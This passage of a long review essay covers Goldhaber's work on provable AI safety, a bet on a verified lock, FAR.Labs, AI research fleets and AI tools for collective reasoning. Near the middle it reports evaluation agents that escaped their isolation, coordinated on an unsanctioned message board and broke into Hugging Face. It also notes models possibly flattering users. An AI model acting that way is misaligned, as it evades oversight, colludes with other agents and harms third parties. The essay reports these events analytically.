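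Omohundro's main answer was that people don't need to bound the network if they check the program or control policy it writes. If the AI can't prove that this output is safe, he wrote, it has "no business taking actions in a dangerous setting". The commenter thought this would be "cripplingly uncompetitive" if people applied it to every dangerous use. Hatfield-Dodds made the same criticism in his talk, because he doubted that explicit programs would match machine learning at what it does best. Omohundro's answer addresses the mathematical objection but not the economic one. It is most convincing for software and control systems, where engineers already write explicit programs and where Goldhaber wanted to start.

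Quinn Dougherty, who wrote the field's newsletter, had reached a similar view by October 2025. In *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, he called proofs about the networks themselves a "nonstarter". His main evidence was a 2024 paper by Jason Gross and colleagues, which Goldhaber had praised in the interview. Even for a toy problem, the computation their proofs required grew almost as fast as the cube of the network's width, so doubling the width would require nearly eight times as much computation.

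Dougherty still wanted AI systems to prove their code correct before running it. But such a proof doesn't close the gap between the specification and the world, so he described verification as one of several layers of "swiss cheese" and rebranded his newsletter accordingly. Omohundro had told him by email that he would rather try to close that gap.

"Rowhammer" attacks on computer memory show why that is difficult. A program rapidly changes the memory cells on either side of a protected one, and electrical interference alters the protected cell without the program writing to it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use this example in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They answer no in *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, because a proof about idealized transistors may not hold for real ones. Omohundro had cited the same attack a year earlier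 as a reason to include electromagnetism in the model. That would stop rowhammer, but it would stop the next such attack only if the new model happened to include the physics that attack relied on.

### A bet on a lock

Hatfield-Dodds found most of the 14 projects too vague to judge, but he called the lock "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach." He predicted that nobody would try to make one, or that it would fail in design, manufacture or use. He offered to bet up to $10,000 at odds of up to ten to one. Omohundro declined, saying he was arguing that the projects should happen, not that they would. Goldhaber accepted, staking $1,000 of his own money against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000.

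They agreed on these terms:

- **By the end of 2026**, somebody must have formally verified a design for a mechanical lock, including a proof that nobody can pick it mechanically, and manufactured at least three consistent copies. Otherwise Hatfield-Dodds wins.
- **By the end of 2027**, experts must have made credible attempts to pick the lock. Goldhaber wins if they all fail, and Hatfield-Dodds wins if one succeeds.
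- **If the facts are unclear**, for instance because no expert makes a credible attempt, each gives half his stake to charity.

The design must allow at least a thousand different keys, and the lock pickers must be able to study it beforehand. Goldhaber at first questioned the need for three copies, arguing that even one working prototype would be an important experiment. Hatfield-Dodds answered that somebody might bend a part a few hours into a public challenge, and Goldhaber agreed. The arbiter is Raemon, who is on the team that runs LessWrong and expected to follow the majority view of his colleagues.

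If p is Goldhaber's chance of winning, and the possibility of a neutral result is ignored, he breaks even when

10,000 × p = 1,000 × (1 − p),

which gives p = 1/11, or about 9 percent. He needed three things to happen: somebody had to verify a design, somebody had to make the locks, and the experts had to fail. If each had a 45 percent chance, given the ones before it, he would just about break even (0.45³ ≈ 0.091).

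Some months later, probably in early 2025, Goldhaber told Hatfield-Dodds that his probability had fallen below 10 percent. He had expected at least one relevant project combining software and physical engineering to start in the previous six months, and none had. At that probability, the bet had roughly zero or negative expected value for him. He didn't concede, because he was still unsure how much AI could speed up the work.

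By early December 2026 there was no public sign of a verified lock, and neither man had declared the bet settled. Hatfield-Dodds will almost certainly win at the end of the month. He will deserve to, since he had listed "won't be attempted" among the ways the project could fail, but the result will be weak evidence about verification. If an expert had picked a verified lock, that would have shown what the model left out. The absence of any lock mostly shows that nobody with the necessary skills and money wanted to make one.

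Commenters asked whether the word "pick" covered custom-made devices, such as a fake key with adjustable cuts and pressure sensors. One argued that defining the term was a large part of the verification problem, so the bettors should leave it to the arbiter. Hackaday's *Defeating The [Works By Design]'s Unpickable Lock* reports that in May 2026 a hobbyist opened an unverified "unpickable" lock by spending over an hour turning a blank key and filing it where the pins had left marks. A proof that covered only thin tools in the keyhole would not have covered this attack.

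### How the post's expectations turned out

Goldhaber and Omohundro reported that many researchers expected AI to prove theorems at the level of human PhDs in about two years, around August 2026. The forecast was right, and it soon looked cautious. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, Live Science reported that month. In November Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic version of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. Both proofs have versions in Lean, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson.

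The post also included a "potential positive scenario" in which groups would adapt Meta's Llama 4 model to write verified software in 2025, and the world's software vulnerabilities would "rapidly disappear". Goldhaber and Omohundro did not give the scenario a probability. It did not happen, and in October 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* ran a headline about fears of an AI-driven "Hackpocalypse".

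Better theorem proving has not yet made verified software normal. *AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* (2026) compares how often leading models' code passed tests with how often it came with a valid proof of correctness. For models released up to April 2026, the gap was roughly 75 to 95 percentage points. It has probably narrowed since, given that autumn's proofs, but somebody still has to specify what an old, badly documented program should do before a prover can verify it. Commenters had also warned Omohundro that programmers would have to change their habits and that physical infrastructure would be slow to replace. He answered that programmers only had to ask AI for verified code, though he suspected they wouldn't do so on a large scale until AI had caused disasters.

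Work on formal methods has increased since 2024. Amazon Web Services verifies Cedar, its language for access permissions, in Lean, and two AI companies, Harmonic and Axiom, have built their work around Lean, according to *Asking the Right Question* (2026). Max von Hippel describes a "formal methods summer", with venture capitalists investing tens to hundreds of millions of dollars in the field. But a proof written by an AI still needs scrutiny. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* (2026) criticizes the common assumption that formal work can't be "slop".

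Britain has made a large public investment through Safeguarded AI, the ARIA program that David Dalrymple set up. As of January 2026, Longterm Wiki's *Provable / Guaranteed Safe AI* put the program's funding at £59 million through 2028. The page is partly machine-written, which makes it a weak source for the figure. It also estimates that current methods can verify networks of about a million parameters, far smaller than any leading model.

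Finally, the post cited a 29 percent chance, from the prediction market Manifold, of an AI "warning shot" before 20 October 2026. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR found in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". This supports the advice to have plans ready by then, but how the market should resolve depends on its own criteria, and one event can't show whether 29 percent was a well-calibrated estimate.

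Goldhaber and Omohundro had expected such an event to create demand for provably secure infrastructure. So far, the most prominent demands have been about the pace of AI development. Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, reported in his newsletter that about 1,337 employees of AI companies had asked the US government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development. "After the warning shots come the pleas", he wrote. The employees' statement asks for technical and governance tools, which could include the last of the 14 projects, hardware to verify whether countries are keeping to an AI treaty. But the employees were asking for help to slow down, while Goldhaber and Omohundro had proposed provable safety partly because they thought a pause would not last.

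## How to run AI safety research: FAR.Labs, fleets of AI agents and a fellowship

Each of the 14 projects needed a team before it could begin, and nobody formed one for the lock. At the time, Goldhaber's day job as director of FAR.Labs was to help small teams get started.

### A coworking space for new agendas

FAR.Labs opened in March 2023, and Goldhaber announced it on LessWrong that September. Its goal, according to *What's New at FAR.AI*, a December 2023 update, was to "incubate and accelerate early-stage organizations and research agendas". The idea was that people working on related problems would share knowledge and support each other if they worked in the same place.

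By then the space had about 40 members, most of them from four anchor organizations. Its users included FAR.AI's staff, the research group AI Impacts and MATS, a program that trains new AI safety researchers. Independent researchers and short-term visitors could also apply. FAR.Labs provided desks, meeting rooms and meals, and hosted short talks, workshops and a weekly seminar with outside speakers. A three-person operations team at FAR.AI ran the space, organized events and supported the nonprofit's researchers.

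FAR.AI itself had only 12 full-time staff. Its leaders, Adam Gleave and Karl Berzins, explored several research agendas at once and put more resources into the most promising ones, while other safety labs bet on one direction. They looked for projects that were too big for a lone academic and of little interest to companies. In 2023 the projects covered the robustness of AI systems, ways of learning what people value, and methods of testing models. In the robustness work, for example, researchers found weaknesses in Go programs that play better than any human.

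A portfolio protects an organization from backing a single wrong idea, but spreading five technical staff over three areas leaves fewer than two people for each. The coworking space was an inexpensive way to widen the range, since its members brought their own projects. It is hard to tell whether the space improved their work. FAR.AI reported 13 papers, but those came from its own research program, and the number of members measures demand for the space rather than its effect on research. A fair test would compare FAR.Labs members with similar groups that worked elsewhere.

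FAR.AI described itself as a "research incubator and accelerator" in 2023, and in 2026 it calls itself a nonprofit for AI security research and adoption. It still has a portfolio, but it now aims to bring the best ideas into use by building prototypes close to the scale of leading models, testing models before their release and advising developers and governments.

### From AI scientist to research fleet

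In January 2025, around the time he left FAR.Labs, Goldhaber published *Building AI Research Fleets*, an essay about what research groups would look like once AI did much of the work. He wrote it with Jesse Hoogland, who runs the AI safety research group Timaeus. They disagreed with the many people in the field who expected somebody to build an "AI scientist" that could take over a human researcher's job.

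Goldhaber and Hoogland started with historical examples. Factory owners broke the craftsman's job into small repeatable tasks along an assembly line instead of building mechanical craftsmen. Trading firms that adopted algorithms ended up with a mixture of bots, mathematicians and engineers, not faster versions of the old trader. Every new technology has its own strengths and weaknesses, so people get the most from it by rearranging their work to suit it. Even if AI eventually outperforms people at everything, Goldhaber and Hoogland argued, the job of "researcher" will change a great deal before then.

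The examples are apt, but the authors picked them because they fit. Automatic elevators replaced elevator operators almost one for one. The essay includes a long reading list on past automation and asks others to write proper case studies, so the historical claim is closer to a hypothesis than a finding.

Institutions are slow to rearrange work, so AI can already do more than organizations know how to use. Goldhaber and Hoogland called this an "institutional overhang." Factories needed new kinds of quality control before assembly lines worked well, and trading firms needed new ways to manage risk. Goldhaber and Hoogland noted that the leading AI companies had already moved away from the academic model, with engineers who work across several projects and central teams that maintain the computing systems.

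Their research fleet would consist of many specialized AI agents under human direction. Some would review literature or prove theorems, and others would run experiments or write up results. Each human researcher would become a kind of middle manager. Today a person writes a prompt and waits for an answer, but in a fleet the AI project leaders would pursue agreed goals on their own and ask the researcher for guidance.

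Such a fleet would look wasteful, with thousands of agents trying slight variations of one approach and nearly all of them failing. Goldhaber and Hoogland thought this was acceptable, as it was when early container ships sailed with half-empty containers. The arithmetic is on their side as long as failures are cheap. Suppose each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, independent of the others. The chance that at least one of 300 attempts succeeds is

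1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 percent.

But somebody also has to find the successes, and cheap computing doesn't help with that. If a reviewer approves every good result and 5 percent of the bad ones, she will end up with about three good results and 15 bad ones.

### The advice

Goldhaber and Hoogland thought AI safety groups would become irrelevant if they didn't adapt as fast as the big companies. They advised individual researchers to spend time every week automating their own work, even when it wasn't yet worth the effort, and to try many tools, since models differ in ways that people only learn by using them. They also warned about "AI slop", the large amount of poor and possibly harmful material that AI produces, and recommended that researchers keep reading things written by people before 2023 to maintain their standards.

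The main advice for organizations was to write things down. An AI model works better with more context, so a group should keep its documentation current and its code and notes in a few large files or repositories that a model can load easily. One person should be responsible for automation. Managers should put up with early mistakes and use them to improve quality control, but nobody should use AI blindly for all their code and research.

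The preference for large files is in some tension with Goldhaber's own relay experiment, in which long notes slowed the players down. A model reads much faster than a person, but people still have to check its work at human reading speed.

Finally, the essay asked the field to share the results of its automation experiments, form small trusted groups that could separate useful methods from hype, and learn from organizations outside AI safety. It also called for more visions of the future, including "sci-fi" ones, but warned against too much theorizing. It recommended that people start with their existing routines and change them step by step.

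### What commenters said

One commenter thought the word "fleet" assumed a particular design. Much of the automation in finance consists of ordinary tools and plug-ins, and a similar mix might suit research better than "vast digital fleets" of agents. The commenter also preferred "augmenting" to "automating", which suggests that research is a single activity that a machine either does or doesn't do. Nobody in the thread answered these points. They are a fair criticism of the essay's imagery but a weaker one of its argument, because a lab that used a mix of tools would also need reorganizing.

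Another commenter expected safety groups to learn most of what they needed from people automating other kinds of research, including work on AI capabilities. That would make the proposed experiments less urgent. The commenter still saw value in getting some hands-on experience and building the infrastructure early, but thought the real obstacle was that funders couldn't make grants fast enough.

The most important objection for safety was that a group of agents can behave in ways that nobody would predict from its individual members. Safety researchers would therefore have to align fleets as well as individual agents. A commenter who had been working on this for a year admitted they didn't know which experiments to run. Another suggestion was to automatically generate a simulation from each fleet's configuration and look for problems there first. The Hugging Face break-in, which hundreds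 of agents joined, suggests that the worry was justified. The essay covers in detail how to coordinate agents to get more research done, but has very little on how to prevent them from coordinating for other purposes.

A researcher who supports the essay regularly gave Claude Sonnet 3.5 a draft paper at the end of the day and asked how the work might be extended. The answers usually sounded interesting and were useless. But one day in November 2024, the model described the larger vision that had led to the paper, which the draft didn't mention and the researcher's graduate students had apparently missed. The researcher could tell at once that this answer was different because they had already had the idea. A new idea of the same quality would have taken much longer to recognize, which is the main difficulty for the essay.

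### Researchers as managers in 2026

The prediction that people would direct while AI did the work has held up well in programming. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that, according to Anthropic, Claude wrote 80 percent of the company's code (*Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*). By October the figure was 90 percent, according to Ducellier's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), an article on Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with its coding tool from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, the person made most of the decisions about what to do and Claude made most of those about how to do it. People who knew more about the subject got more work out of Claude per instruction, as one would expect if they were acting as managers.

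In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings from its own models.

The managerial role may not last. Anthropic also tested whether Claude could choose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web reports that Claude matched the human researcher's judgment 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. Goldhaber and Hoogland described a transition period, and judging by these figures, it could be short.

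All this automation has sped up research less than the share of code might suggest. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic judged that AI had made its internal research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). A simple calculation shows how both can be true. If coding takes half of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

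1 / (0.5 + 0.5/10) ≈ 1.8.

Even if coding were instant, the work would only go twice as fast. The other half of the time might remain because institutions haven't adapted, as Goldhaber and Hoogland would say, or because experiments take a long time to run, which no reorganization would fix.

Evidence for the overhang is clearer outside the AI companies. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports a survey of 1,260 social scientists, conducted in February and March of that year. 81 percent had tried chatbots in their research, but only 20 percent had adopted agents that write and run analysis code by themselves. Some of those who hadn't adopted agents may have had good reasons to wait.

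The claim that waste doesn't matter has held up worst. In 2026 an alignment researcher spent a month building a tool to help one person make sense of the work of many agents running in parallel, and concluded that human attention limits the whole system. Anyone can start a hundred agents, but the researcher estimates that the field has a few thousand people, perhaps 30 of them highly productive. Those 30 shouldn't spend their days reading a hundred mediocre reports.

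The agents also tended to find the same three to five papers and discuss the same points, even when the researcher asked for variety. This undermines the calculation about 300 attempts, which assumed that each was independent. If the agents use only ten basic approaches among them, 300 attempts give little better odds than ten, and with a 1 percent chance per attempt, the chance of at least one success falls from 95 percent to about 10 percent. When the agents kept shared notes, they kept adding material and rarely removed any. The tool had produced only "okay" results in trials with three agents.

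This is much less of a problem in mathematics, where a program such as Lean can check a proof without taking up a mathematician's time. That is one reason AI has advanced so quickly there. Some alignment research can be checked automatically too, mostly experiments with a clear score, but a person still has to judge the answers to open-ended questions. One commenter on the fleets essay suggested that people write the specifications and tests and leave the code to AI, but nobody knows how to write tests for those questions.

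### The fellowship on AI for human reasoning

If human judgment is the scarce resource, it makes sense to ask whether AI can improve it. The Future of Life Foundation (FLF) ran a program to explore that question in 2025, after Goldhaber joined. He was one of the people who posted FLF's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* on LessWrong that May.

FLF argued that AI would change the world quickly and that leaders might be confused about what was happening, or understand it and still fail to act together. Better tools could help people follow events, make decisions they would stand by and coordinate with others, which might calm races between AI developers. FLF thought this could be "decisive in averting existential risk", whether AI progress was gradual or sudden. It also hoped the tools would stop small self-interested groups from exploiting everyone else. But such groups can use coordination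 tools too, and FLF didn't explain in the announcement why the wider public would gain more from them.

The program ran for 12 weeks, from 14 July to 3 October, and combined a research fellowship with a startup incubator. Fellows received between $25,000 and $50,000, shared office space in the San Francisco Bay Area and advice from experts. They were to plan and build prototypes, then present them to possible funders, including FLF, which was open to supporting some fellows afterwards or helping them start new organizations. Like FAR.Labs, the program brought people together to start things, but FLF chose the subject and paid the participants.

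One fellow built a bot that writes Community Notes, the short corrections that appear under misleading posts on the social network X. Ordinary users write and rate these notes, and X shows those that people with different views find helpful. According to nathanpmyoung in *World's First AI Community Note*, the bot wrote the first AI-written note that X ever displayed. Over the next three weeks or so, people saw its notes more than 700,000 times.

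The bot receives posts for which enough users have requested a note. An AI search service gathers articles, and Claude drafts a note with a link. The bot then opens the link to check that the page supports the note, because language models often invent web addresses. Further filters remove notes on sarcastic posts, notes that mostly agree with the post, and notes claiming that something did not happen. Such denials were a persistent problem because the bot would make them after seeing only a few search results. The bot's maker called it "mediocre" and was still adding filters. People saw the notes, but the view counts don't measure whether anyone changed their mind.

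Other fellows measured changes of mind directly. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) wanted to tell good influence from bad without first deciding which political opinions are correct. Their standard was the deliberative poll, in which a representative group of citizens reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups, questions experts and answers the same survey before and after. If talking to an AI moves people's opinions in the same direction as these polls do, that is some evidence that its influence is healthy.

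With support from FLF and other funders, they had 4,088 Americans talk to one of six leading models. Three quarters discussed policy proposals from earlier deliberative polls, 65 in all, and the rest talked about travel. The policy conversations lasted about ten minutes, and about 44 percent of those participants said they had changed their views. Average views on the proposals tended to shift in the same direction as in the deliberative polls. The travel group showed no such pattern, so discussing the proposals seems to have caused the shifts. The six models had very similar effects.

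The average gap between Democrats and Republicans had shrunk by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale in the deliberative polls, but it barely changed after the AI conversations (+0.03). Opinions overall became slightly more spread out, though not significantly more than in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, which a stranger from the other party is less likely to do. They also warn developers against training models to score well on the benchmark, since an AI could produce the same shifts by worse means.

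In *Polis 2.0*, Kroner Dale, Narayanan and Megill describe another project, a survey on AI policy. Over 1,000 Americans wrote short statements about AI and voted on each other's, casting 87,317 votes. The software sorted the voters into a group of 773 who strongly favored regulation and a more Republican group of 273 who were more optimistic about AI and more worried about government overreach. Both groups agreed with many of the same statements, including one that social media should clearly label AI-made posts. These shared statements would at least give a legislator a place to start, though it is easier to find agreement on general statements than on the text of a law.

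### Is AI improving any community's reasoning?

Six weeks after the fellowship ended, Goldhaber asked on LessWrong whether anyone knew of a community where AI was already improving how people reasoned together. He wanted cases where AI was part of how a group settled disputes or made decisions, such as a forum where bots added evidence and made the best case for each side. He asked about communities because most of their members are unpaid and have little reason to keep using something that doesn't help. An example among geologists would impress him more than one among AI researchers, who might simply be enthusiastic about AI.

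His best guess was forecasting groups. The nearest example he could give was X, where users ask the chatbot Grok to settle arguments and bots now write Community Notes, but he considered it a platform and not really a community. He also hoped someone would build a benchmark for choosing where a group should go to lunch, and offered to pay for it. By early December 2025, Goldhaber's question had received no comments.

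A few months later, Li and Bakker (2026) provided better evidence on Community Notes in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*. From November 2025 to January 2026, their own AI writer produced 1,614 notes on X. They compared these with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people. A rating counts as 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for unhelpful. Among politically neutral raters, the AI notes scored about 0.10 higher than the human notes.

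Li and Bakker stress that the AI notes did better across the political spectrum, which is true on average, but the size of the advantage varied a lot. In their model with three groups of raters, it was about 0.095 on the left and only 0.012 on the right. The AI notes did particularly well on health and conspiracy theories, where there are good sources to cite, and had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content.

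X displayed 13 percent of the AI notes and 18 percent of the human ones. Much of this gap may be due to timing, because an AI writer could only start once enough users had flagged a post. Its notes usually came later and collected fewer ratings, which lowers a note's score. When Li and Bakker counted only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher than the human ones (0.21 against 0.18).

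Community Notes comes closer than most research labs to the kind of institution Goldhaber and Hoogland asked for. Machines write large numbers of notes and tens of thousands of people sort them, so no single expert has to read everything. The AI writers' share has grown quickly, and in the first three weeks of May 2026, eight of them wrote 50.3 percent of all visible notes, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*.

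However, fewer people have been taking part in Community Notes. Indicator's *Grok is this true* describes research finding that requests for notes, contributors, notes and ratings all fell in the three months after X launched Grok. Renault and colleagues also saw a large drop in proposed notes and suspected that people were using chatbots instead of Community Notes, though their study couldn't establish the cause. This complicates Goldhaber's test because he expected unpaid members to abandon a tool that didn't help them, but some on X may have left because the tool did the work for them, even though the system still needs people to vote.
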